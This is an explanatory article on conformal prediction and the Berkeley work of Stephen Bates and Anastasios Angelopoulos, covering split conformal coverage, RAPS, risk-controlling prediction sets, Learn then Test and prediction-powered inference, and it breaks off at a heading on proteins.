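# Stephen Bates, Anastasios Angelopoulos and conformal prediction at Berkeley

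## What is conformal prediction, and who took it up at Berkeley?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a machine learning model's outputs into prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user fixes in advance. For example, a classifier that reads medical scans would return a list of diagnoses instead of only the most likely one. If the user set the rate at 90%, the list would include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time across many patients. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. It also holds for any data distribution, which is why statisticians call such methods distribution-free.

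Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. From 2020, the statistician Stephen Bates and the doctoral student Anastasios Angelopoulos, both then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a series of papers applying it to deep neural networks and extending it to other kinds of error.

### The split conformal procedure

Most classifiers assign a number to each possible answer. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which outputs one positive number per class, with all the numbers summing to one. These numbers can't be relied on as probabilities, because a network can overfit its training data and put 0.99 on a wrong class. Conformal prediction starts with the softmax outputs and corrects them using data the network wasn't trained on.

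The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, in which the user divides the labelled data into two parts, one for training and one for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, their tutorial on the subject, describe a procedure that comes to this:

1. Train a model on the first part of the data. Any kind of model will do.
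2. Choose a conformal score s(x, y), a number that is large when the answer y fits the input x badly according to the model. For a classifier, one simple choice is one minus the softmax output of class y.
3. Compute the score of each of the n examples in the calibration set (the labelled examples that the user kept out of training), using the true label each time.
4. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error level the user tolerates, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
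5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 999 calibration examples and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 1000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every class whose softmax output is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. A sharp photograph for which the network assigns 0.97 to "fox squirrel" then gets a set with one class, while a blurred photograph with top outputs of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18 gets a set with three. If every output is below 0.15, the set is empty, which is an oddity of this particular score.

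The same method works when the answer is a number, such as a temperature. The score is then usually the absolute residual, which is the distance between the model's prediction and the true value. The prediction set is an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction, so it has the same width for every input. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals where the data are noisier.

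### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. For split conformal prediction it obeys

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where the upper bound requires that no two scores tie.

The lower bound follows from counting ranks. The test example's true answer lands in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. If the test example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, that score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks when it is ranked together with the n calibration scores. The chance that it holds rank k or lower is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. In the example above, it is 900/1000, or exactly 90%.

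Rounding up adds less than one to k, and so less than 1/(n+1) to the fraction, which gives the upper bound. Ties can push coverage above this bound. In the textbook draft *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove a version of the bound that adds the probability of a tie between the test score and a calibration score. In practice, a user can remove ties by adding a vanishingly small amount of random noise to the scores.

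The n+1 in the formula matters most for small calibration sets. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of 90/101, about 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula gives the 91st instead, which raises coverage to 90.1%. With only eight examples, the formula calls for the ninth-smallest score, which does not exist, so the threshold is conventionally set to infinity and the prediction set includes every possible answer.

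This argument holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were pure noise, the sets would be random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. So a report that a conformal method "achieved 90% coverage" shows little more than that someone implemented it correctly. The more useful comparison between methods is how small their sets are and whether the sets grow on hard inputs, both of which depend mostly on the choice of score.

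### Marginal and conditional coverage

The guarantee above is for marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all inputs. This average can be high even when the sets fail for an entire group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the other 10%. Sets that always contain the truth for members of A, and never for members of B, have 90% marginal coverage.

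Conditional coverage is a stronger property, requiring coverage of at least 1 − α for each particular input. A patient would presumably prefer it, since it applies to people like them rather than to the clinic's average. No useful method can guarantee it in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that when the inputs vary continuously, any procedure with conditional coverage under every distribution must, at every input, include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer is a number, the expected length of the interval is infinite. A procedure that ignored the data and returned all answers with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, would do as well.

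The proof starts with any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and constructs a second distribution that equals the first except that with a tiny probability ε it produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under this second distribution, y is the right answer at x, so the procedure has to include it. But when ε is small enough, a sample of n examples almost never contains that pair, so samples from the two distributions are nearly always alike. The procedure therefore has to include y under the original distribution too.

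Weaker versions are possible. If the user names a few groups in advance, such as age bands, and calibrates separately within each, then coverage holds in every group, as Vovk documented in 2012. But each group needs its own calibration examples.

The guarantee also averages over the random draw of the calibration set, but a real user has only one such set. With that set fixed, coverage on future data is a definite number near 1 − α. Across possible draws, this number follows a Beta distribution, provided that the examples are independent and the scores do not tie. For n = 999 and α = 0.1, its standard deviation is just under one percentage point. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. A user who wants protection against an unlucky draw can set a second number, δ, the allowed probability that the calibration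 fails to meet α. Much of the Berkeley group's work on risk control takes this form.

### When the data shift

The rank argument assumes only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeability is a weak assumption by the standards of statistics, but deployed systems often violate it.

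Suppose a hospital calibrates a diagnostic model on scans split evenly between infants and adults, then uses it on patients of whom 95% are adults. The test score is no longer equally likely to hold each rank. If the new inputs are harder for the model, high ranks become more common and coverage drops below 1 − α, but the procedure does not detect the drop. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas published a remedy in 2019. They weight each calibration score by how much more likely its input is under the new mix than under the old, then take the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the user knows both mixes.

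The Berkeley group partly addressed two harder cases. In one, protein design, an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to choose which to make next, so the test inputs depend on the training data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. They recovered the coverage guarantee with weights that account for every design distribution the model could have induced if one training example had been swapped for the candidate. The engineer must know, or estimate well, how the training and designed proteins were drawn, which is often realistic in a laboratory but seldom elsewhere.

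The other case is a stream of data that changes in unknown ways. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, adjust the threshold after each observation. The update raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit, and *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) writes it as a gradient step. At α = 0.1, a miss moves the threshold nine times as far as a hit at the same step size. The steps shrink at a rate that keeps long-run coverage near the target even if an adversary chooses the data. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold also converges to its best value. With constant steps it never converges, and the method returns empty sets or sets that contain every possible answer infinitely often. The guarantee against an adversary covers only the long run, so coverage can still be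 poor for a stretch. The method also needs the true answer after each prediction.

### The method before 2020

Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of randomness. Vovk studied under Andrey Kolmogorov at Moscow State University and worked on what it means for a finite sequence to be random. The conformal score derives from that theory's notion of randomness deficiency, which measures how atypical one element of a sequence is. This history comes from Angelopoulos and Bates, who draw partly on Vovk's recollections. Vovk, Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik built the framework between 1996 and 1999. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. That book, the first on the subject, came out in 2005.

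The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, used all the data for training instead of setting some aside for calibration. For each candidate answer, it added the test input with that answer to the data, retrained the model, and kept the answer if the new example did not stand out from the rest. This makes good use of scarce data, but a network with 1,000 image classes would need 1,000 training runs per photograph. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002, and only that version is practical for large networks.

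Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues then made the method popular among statisticians in the United States. Their 2018 paper on regression, written with Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo and Ryan Tibshirani, contains the first proof of the upper bound on coverage. Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Candès introduced conformalized quantile regression in 2019. The model estimates a low and a high quantile of the answer for each input, and the calibration step widens or narrows the interval between them, so its width can vary with the input. In 2020 Romano, Matteo Sesia and Candès introduced a similar method for classification, which adds up softmax outputs starting with the most likely class.

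By 2020 the theory was well developed, but there was little evidence from large neural networks. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) said they knew of only four earlier works that tested conformal methods on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification: Hechtlinger and colleagues (2018), Park and colleagues (2019), Cauchois and colleagues (2020), and Messoudi and colleagues (2020). They thought all four needed further experiments before anyone could judge whether the methods were practical. They had a reason to understate earlier work because they were introducing their own method, but readers can check the four works they named.

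### The people

Bates came to the subject from statistics. According to the MIT Jameel Clinic's profile *Stephen Bates*, he took a degree in statistics and mathematics at Harvard and a doctorate at Stanford under Candès, then went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Jordan, who works across statistics and machine learning. He joined MIT as an assistant professor in September 2023, according to the MIT School of Engineering's page *Stephen Bates*. The earlier entries in his list *Publications and preprints* are mostly about genetics and variable selection, and the image classifier paper is the first with "conformal" in its title.

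Angelopoulos studied electrical engineering at Stanford and earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Jordan and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. He stayed on as a postdoc with the computer scientist Ion Stoica, according to Stanford Data Science's page *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, and now runs the AI evaluation company Arena.

In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates credit Lei, Wasserman and colleagues with introducing conformal prediction to thousands of researchers, including themselves and Candès, who supervised Bates. The first paper Angelopoulos and Bates wrote together on the subject, with Malik and Jordan, modified the 2020 classification method of Romano, Sesia and Candès for ImageNet and called the result RAPS.

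## How did RAPS and risk-controlling prediction sets work?

RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) is a conformal score for classifiers that choose among many classes. It penalizes unlikely classes to keep prediction sets small. The paper on it came out in September 2020. In January 2021 its four authors and the statistician Lihua Lei introduced risk-controlling prediction sets, which limit other kinds of error, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a model fails to name.

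### Adaptive prediction sets

RAPS modifies adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano, Sesia and Candès designed in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) to make coverage more even between easy and hard inputs. With the simplest conformal score, one minus the softmax output, the prediction set includes every class whose probability passes a cut-off, and the cut-off is the same for every input. On a hard image, the probability may spread over so many classes that few of them pass. Romano and colleagues point out that this can give poor conditional coverage even when the model has learned the right probabilities.

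APS imitates an oracle that knows the true probability of every class. To reach 90% coverage on an input, the oracle adds up probabilities from the most likely class down and stops when the total reaches 0.9. With three classes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it returns the first two. A real network's probabilities are only estimates, so APS adds them up the same way but uses the calibration set to choose the stopping point. If stopping at 0.93 includes the true class for 90% of the calibration images, APS stops at 0.93 on new images too. The conformal score of a class is therefore its own probability plus that of every class ranked above it.

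APS goes wrong when there are many classes. Suppose a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes assigns 0.80 to one class and 0.08 to another, and spreads the remaining 0.12 evenly over the other 998. To raise the total from 0.88 to 0.93, APS has to add 416 of those, so the set has 418 classes. In a real network the tiny probabilities differ slightly, but mostly because of noise, so the order of these classes is mostly chance. If noise puts the true class of enough calibration images far down this order, the threshold has to rise to cover them, and the sets for other images grow as well.

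### The RAPS penalty

RAPS adds a charge for low rank:

s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · p(x, y) + λ · (rank(x, y) − k_reg)⁺

Here p(x, y) is the network's probability for class y, and ρ(x, y) is the total probability of the classes ranked above it. The number u is a random draw between 0 and 1 that determines whether a class at the border is included, which changes the set by at most one class and lets coverage come out at 90% instead of slightly above. The last term is the penalty. The superscript plus means negative values count as zero, so the first k_reg classes get no penalty and each rank after that adds λ. With k_reg = 5, the penalty is λ for the sixth class and 2λ for the seventh. Setting λ = 0 gives APS.

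In the same example, with λ = 0.01, k_reg = 5 and u = 1, the tenth class now scores about 0.931, so a threshold of 0.93 limits the set to nine classes. The actual threshold would be somewhat higher, because the penalty also raises the scores of calibration images whose true class ranks low. But even a threshold of 1.00 would give a set of only 16 classes.

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any score, so RAPS keeps the guarantee for all values of λ and k_reg, as long as the user picks them without looking at the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that RAPS with a heavy penalty never gives a larger set than a fixed-length list. Let k* be the smallest number for which the top k* classes contain the true label for enough of the calibration images. If λ = 1 and k_reg is at most k*, every RAPS set lies inside the top k* classes, which is not guaranteed for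 APS.

### The ImageNet test

The main test used nine pretrained networks that were standard in 2020. In each of 100 random splits, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 20,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 20,000, with a coverage target of 90%. They used separate images to choose values of λ and k_reg that kept the sets small. APS and RAPS both achieved almost exactly 90% coverage, as the theory guarantees.

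RAPS produced much smaller sets than APS. With ResNet-152, a network that ranks the right class first on 78% of the images, the average set had 10.4 classes under APS and 2.11 under RAPS. The best fixed size, which gives every image nearly the same number of classes, averaged 2.63. The gap between APS and RAPS was widest for the Inception network, at 89.1 classes against 5.32. Most of the gain over APS came from cutting off the tail of unlikely classes, which a fixed-size set also does. With ResNet-152, RAPS sets were about 20% smaller on average than the fixed-size sets, and their size also varies with the difficulty of the image.

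LAC, a simple score equal to one minus the softmax output, produced smaller sets than RAPS. In an appendix, its sets averaged 1.76 classes on ResNet-152, against 2.09 for RAPS in the same run. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports consistently smaller sets for LAC than for APS or RAPS. LAC's sets are smaller because they often miss the true class on hard images. When the true class was the network's fourth, fifth or sixth guess, LAC's sets contained it 23% of the time, and when it was the seventh or lower, they never did.

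Temperature scaling may also have made APS look worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it before comparing the methods, dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant T so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), raising T typically enlarges APS and RAPS sets. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and correcting this requires a T above 1, so the scaling could account for part of the 10.4.

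Newer scores have overtaken RAPS. SAPS, the method in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023), gave smaller sets and more even coverage than RAPS with k_reg = 1 on tasks with many classes. In *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Karimi and Samavi (2024) also report smaller sets than RAPS, and note that searching for a good λ adds to the computation RAPS requires.

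### Coverage on hard images

Marginal coverage of 90% can hide failures on hard inputs, and a method that shortens the longest sets might be expected to make this worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a table that bears this out for strong penalties. It groups the test images by the size of their prediction sets, using ResNet-152 and k_reg = 5:

| Labels in the set | Coverage, λ = 0 (APS) | Coverage, λ = 0.01 | Coverage, λ = 1 |
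|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 to 3 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 91% | no such sets |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 86% | no such sets |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | no such sets | no such sets |

Under λ = 1, sets of four to six labels contained the true label only 83% of the time, and 6,051 of the 20,000 images received such a set. A doctor who saw one would face a 17% error rate, although the method's guaranteed overall error rate was 10%. Coverage of 93% and 94% on the easy images kept overall coverage near 90%. APS, by contrast, has too much coverage in its largest sets and slightly too little in its smallest.

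They responded by measuring the unevenness and tuning λ to reduce it. A method with exact conditional coverage would cover 90% of the images within each size group, so the worst gap between a group's coverage and 90% shows how far a method is from that ideal. For ResNet-152, choosing λ to minimize this gap on the tuning images reduced it from 7.0 percentage points under APS to 4.1 under RAPS. The gap fell for all nine networks.

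Angelopoulos and colleagues also argued that conditional coverage is the wrong goal when the image almost completely determines the label. A perfect classifier could reach exactly 90% coverage on each image only by returning an empty set one time in ten, which nobody wants. That is a good reason not to require exactly 90% coverage, but it doesn't answer a patient who asks for at least 90%.

Coverage can be even across set sizes but uneven across groups of people. Suppose that two equally large groups of patients all receive sets of three labels, which contain the truth for every member of one group and for 80% of the other. A check by set size would show 90% coverage, matching a 90% target. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, a paper Jordan co-wrote, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) say that such checks depend heavily on the choice of groups and on having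 enough data in each. They instead train a second classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the truth. If conditional coverage held, no such classifier could beat a constant forecast of 90%, so one that does so on fresh data has found a failure. If the classifier doesn't beat that forecast, this is only weak evidence of conditional coverage, since a better classifier might.

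More even coverage also means larger sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues searched λ between 0.00001 and 0.002 for even coverage, and between 0.001 and 0.5 for small sets. With k_reg = 5, the average ResNet-152 set has 7.2 labels at λ = 0.001 and 2.6 at λ = 0.2. The 2.11-label sets and the 4.1-point gap came from separate tuning runs, so a user should not expect both at once.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

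Coverage counts all misses equally, but a radiologist would much rather see a system leave "normal" off the list than "stroke". Similarly, when an image has ten correct labels, a set that contains nine of them is better than one that contains none, yet coverage counts both as misses. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) let the user choose a loss that reflects such differences. The risk is the expected value of this loss on new data.

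The user then sets two numbers, α and δ. A procedure produces (α, δ)-risk-controlling prediction sets if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the sets have a risk of at most α. For example, if α and δ are both 0.1 and the loss is the share of true labels missed, at least 90% of possible calibration sets would lead to a system that misses no more than 10% of the true labels on average. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the prediction sets are the tolerance regions that statisticians have studied since the 1940s.

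The method needs a family of nested sets controlled by a single setting, so that raising the setting can only add answers. Bates and colleagues call this setting λ, though it is unrelated to the RAPS penalty. For a classifier, raising λ could mean lowering the probability a class needs to enter the set. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that adding answers to a set never increases the loss. The share of true labels missed meets this condition, but the share of returned labels that are wrong does not, because adding a wrong label can raise it.

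Calibration has three steps:

1. For each λ, compute the average loss on the calibration set, called the empirical risk.
2. Add a safety margin to get an upper confidence bound, which is a number that lies above the true risk at that λ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which the bound is below α there and at every larger λ.

The bound in step 2 is pointwise: it holds with probability 1 − δ at any one λ chosen in advance. Step 3 searches over many values of λ, which would normally require a stronger bound that holds at all of them at once. Otherwise the search might pick a bad λ that happened to look good on the sample.

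Monotonicity removes this problem. Let λ* be a setting at which the true risk equals α. Since the risk never rises as λ grows, the procedure can fail only by choosing a λ below λ*. Under step 3, this can happen only if the bound at λ* is also below α, and so below the true risk there, which has probability at most δ. Although λ* is unknown, it does not depend on the calibration data, so a pointwise bound is enough.

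For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded numbers can differ from its expected value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034, so guaranteeing a risk of α = 0.1 requires an empirical risk below about 0.066. Ten times as much data shrinks the margin to 0.011 and raises that threshold to about 0.089. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, even an empirical risk of zero would be too high.

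Bates and colleagues present the Hoeffding margin only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation allows 87 errors in the 1,000 examples, while the Hoeffding margin allows 66. For other bounded losses, they recommend a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which becomes tighter when the losses vary little across examples.

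They tested this on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with objects from 80 categories. The loss was the share of an image's correct labels that the set missed, and they set α = δ = 0.1. They calibrated on 4,000 images and tested on 1,000, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. The procedure kept the risk at the intended level. They also ran a conformal method that required the set to contain every correct label with 90% probability, and its sets were larger. This comparison shows the benefit of a more forgiving goal, not that one calibration method is better than the other. The loss ignores wrong labels in the set, so the guarantee doesn't limit them.

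The choice of loss can matter a lot, as in their example of colon images that contain several polyps. A model could capture most of the polyp pixels in an image and still miss a small polyp completely. They therefore calculated the share of each polyp that was missed and averaged those shares, so that a small polyp counts as much as a large one.

The evidence from protein structure prediction is weaker. With only 35 calibration proteins, the exact bounds were too loose to be useful, so Bates and his coauthors used a large-sample approximation instead. They also lacked the true distances between parts of each protein, so they generated stand-ins from the predictions of AlphaFold, the model under test. The experiment therefore shows that the calibration can be run on this kind of data, but not how well it would handle AlphaFold's real errors.

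Bates and colleagues advise using about 1,000 calibration points for α = 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01, and about 10,000 for 0.001. Smaller calibration sets make the prediction sets larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. The choice of δ matters less, because the margin grows only slowly as δ shrinks.

### Conformal Risk Control

*Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), dropped δ and bounded the risk on average. Its rule again requires a monotone loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, it picks the smallest λ whose empirical risk is at most α − (1 − α)/n. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this limit is about 0.099, compared with 0.066 under the Hoeffding rule.

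The small correction comes from assuming that the test example, whose loss the user can't see, has the maximum loss of 1. If the average loss over the test example and the 1,000 calibration examples is still at most α, then it's at most α whatever the test example's real loss. The λ chosen this way is at least as large as the one a user would choose after seeing all 1,001 losses, and since loss never increases as λ grows, its loss is no higher. Because the examples are exchangeable, the test example is no different from the others on average, so its expected loss is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this rule is the same as split conformal prediction.

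The user gives up assurance about the particular calibration set they have. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that the bound, like marginal coverage, holds on average over calibration sets. With independent examples, no tied scores and a loss of 0 or 1, nearly half of all calibration sets of 1,000 examples would lead to a risk above 0.1. The excess is usually small, but a risk-controlling procedure with δ = 0.1 would allow the risk to exceed 0.1 for at most a tenth of calibration sets. In return, the user gets smaller prediction sets and needs only exchangeable data, whereas the proofs for risk-controlling sets assume independent draws.

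Under mild conditions, the averaged rule's risk is only about 1/n below α. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves valid rules of this type while still assuming only exchangeability.

Monotonicity is a more serious restriction. A user may want a classifier to answer only when it is confident, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. Raising the confidence cut-off removes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate can go up. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) says the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly with losses like this. He replaces monotonicity with stability, which means that adding or removing one example hardly changes the risk of the chosen setting. For general bounded losses and a fixed grid of settings, his bound allows the risk to exceed α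 by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also gives guarantees on a grid, which are useful when the calibration set is large relative to the number of settings. The Berkeley group had already avoided the monotonicity requirement in 2021 with Learn then Test, which treats choosing a setting as a multiple hypothesis testing problem.

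## How did Learn then Test and prediction-powered inference go beyond prediction sets?

Learn then Test chooses a model's settings so that an error rate stays below a fixed level, even if that rate rises and falls as the settings change. Prediction-powered inference estimates a quantity, such as the share of galaxies with spiral arms, by combining a few true labels with many model predictions. The Berkeley group released the first in October 2021 and the second in January 2023. Like conformal prediction, both use a small set of labelled examples to correct a model without assuming it is right.

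### Testing each setting

A program might label photographs by returning every label whose estimated probability reaches a threshold, and its user might want few of the returned labels to be false. If the four most likely labels for one photograph are "dog", "cat", "ball" and "grass", and only "cat" is false, then lowering the threshold to add them one at a time changes the share of false labels from 0 to 1/2, then to 1/3 and 1/4. Risk-controlling prediction sets cannot use this share as their loss, because they require a loss that never rises as the sets grow.

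Without monotonicity, a search over many thresholds may settle on a bad one that looks good by luck, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, apply the standard tools for it:

1. List the candidate settings in advance, such as the 1,001 thresholds 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. A null hypothesis is a default claim that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it.
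3. Compute a p-value for each setting from its average loss on the calibration set. A small p-value means that such a low loss would be unlikely if the risk really exceeded α.
4. Apply a multiple-testing rule that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at δ or below.
5. Use any setting whose null hypothesis the rule rejected.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a risk of at most α. The user can therefore choose among them by any criterion, even one computed from the same calibration data. For the photograph labeller, the natural choice is the lowest threshold that passes, because it returns the most labels.

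The p-values come from concentration inequalities like the one used for the Hoeffding margin. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its average r on n examples is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value exp(−2n(α − r)²). With 4,000 images, α = 0.2 and an average false share of 0.18, the p-value is exp(−3.2), or about 0.04. Angelopoulos and his coauthors use a sharper combination of two inequalities, which gives about 0.002 here.

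### Two multiple-testing rules

The simplest rule for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With δ = 0.1 and 1,001 thresholds, each p-value has to be below about 0.0001, so the threshold with a false share of 0.18 fails. This is stricter than necessary because the correction counts each threshold as a separate chance of error, even though neighbouring thresholds return nearly the same labels and so tend to pass or fail together.

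Fixed sequence testing needs no correction for the number of settings. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, tests them one at a time at the full level δ, and stops at the first one whose null hypothesis isn't rejected. A p-value of 0.04 or 0.002 is now small enough. To make any false rejection, the procedure must reach the first setting in the order whose risk exceeds α and reject its null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most δ. If it doesn't reject that hypothesis, it stops, so it can't make a false rejection later.

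The guarantee holds for any order, but a poor order can end the search early. For false labels, a sensible order starts with high thresholds, which admit only the labels the model scores highest. If the safe settings might lie anywhere, the user can start from, say, 20 points and test each sequence at δ/20. A more general rule, which Frank Bretz and colleagues developed for clinical trials in 2009, gives each hypothesis a share of δ and, when a hypothesis is rejected, passes its share to its neighbours.

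The gain over Bonferroni depends on the problem, though Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as large. They tested the rules on the MS COCO photographs, using 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for checking, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The loss was the share of returned labels that were false. In a second run with a laxer α = 0.5, the median set had six labels under fixed sequence testing and five under Bonferroni. At the 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles, the two rules gave sets of the same size. With thousands of calibration images and a lax target, even the strict Bonferroni cut-off reduces set size only slightly.

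The guarantee here limits false labels but not missed ones, the reverse of the group's earlier test on these photographs.

### Several errors at once, and levels out of reach

Learn then Test can also limit several error rates together. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on Detectron2, an object detector from Facebook AI Research that finds the objects in a photograph, outlines each one and names it. They controlled one error rate for each task:

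- for finding, the share of real objects that the detector missed or misnamed;
- for outlining, one minus the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where overlap means the pixels inside both outlines divided by the pixels inside either;
- for naming, the share of reported objects whose set of possible names left out the right one.

A reported object that matches nothing in the photograph counts as a naming error, which makes the last rate hard to keep low.

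A grid of 50 × 5 × 25 values for the detector's three settings gave 6,250 combinations. A combination is safe only if all three error rates are within their limits, so its p-value is the largest of the three individual p-values. Under Bonferroni with δ = 0.1, that p-value must be below 0.000016. The limits were 0.5 for both finding and outlining. For naming, the limit is 0.25 in the paper's captions and 0.75 in its text, possibly because one is an error rate and the other a coverage rate.

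Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the procedure controlled all three rates over 1,000 random splits of 5,000 photographs, each using 3,000 for calibration. The naming error came close to its limit, while the other two stayed well below theirs because the researchers first chose the combinations with the smallest sets of names and only then considered finding and outlining.

In another experiment, an image classifier had to reject unfamiliar images while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of familiar ones, and its prediction sets for the images it accepted had to miss the true label at most 1% of the time. Under the rule that passes δ between neighbours, the procedure broke these limits 10% of the time, the most that δ = 0.1 allows.

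Some error levels cannot be achieved. A procedure that limits only missed labels can always meet its target by returning every label, but a classifier that must limit the error rate among its answers has no such fallback. If 30% of its answers are wrong even when it is most confident, no confidence cut-off will bring the error down to 15%. Every test should then fail, and the procedure abstains, returning no setting.

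Too little data can have the same effect. With a limit of 15%, a cut-off that only ten calibration images pass has a p-value of 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, even if all ten answers are right. Fixed sequence testing would stop immediately if it started from that cut-off. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested such a classifier on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, they left out cut-offs that fewer than 25 images passed.

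The guarantees are again only marginal, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors could therefore fall on one race, sex or type of object.

### Estimating a quantity in the world

Learn then Test still measures a model's own errors, whereas prediction-powered inference uses the model to measure something else. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, published in *Science* in November 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues considered a scientist who has true measurements for a few cases and model predictions for many. The scientist wants a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%.

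Treating the predictions as true gives a narrow interval that may be in the wrong place, because the model may err more in one direction than the other. Using only the true measurements is safe, but the interval is wide. Prediction-powered inference uses the true measurements to estimate the model's average error and then subtracts it. For a mean, the estimate is

(average prediction on the N unlabelled cases) − (average of prediction minus truth on the n labelled cases).

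The second term cancels the model's bias on average, whatever the model. The standard error is

√(σ²_error/n + σ²_pred/N),

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and σ_pred that of the predictions. With labels alone it is σ_Y/√n, where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the true outcomes. If there are many unlabelled cases, the second part of the sum is tiny. The gain then comes from replacing the spread of the outcomes with the spread of the errors.

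Suppose a yes-or-no outcome is "yes" about half the time, and there are 400 labelled cases and 40,000 unlabelled ones. The outcomes and the model's predictions both have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the model is right 96% of the time, its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2. With labels alone, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.5/√400 = 0.049 on either side of the estimate. The prediction-powered interval extends 1.96 × √(0.04/400 + 0.25/40,000), or about 0.020. Without the predictions, an interval that narrow would require about 2,350 labels.

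Suppose also that the predictions average 0.54 on the unlabelled cases and are, on average, 0.02 too high on the labelled ones. The estimate is then 0.52, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.54. A scientist who took the predictions as true would report 0.54 plus or minus 0.005, an interval that excludes 0.52.

The same correction works for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, because each minimizes an average loss. The method corrects the slope of that loss instead of the mean.

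### A test on proteins

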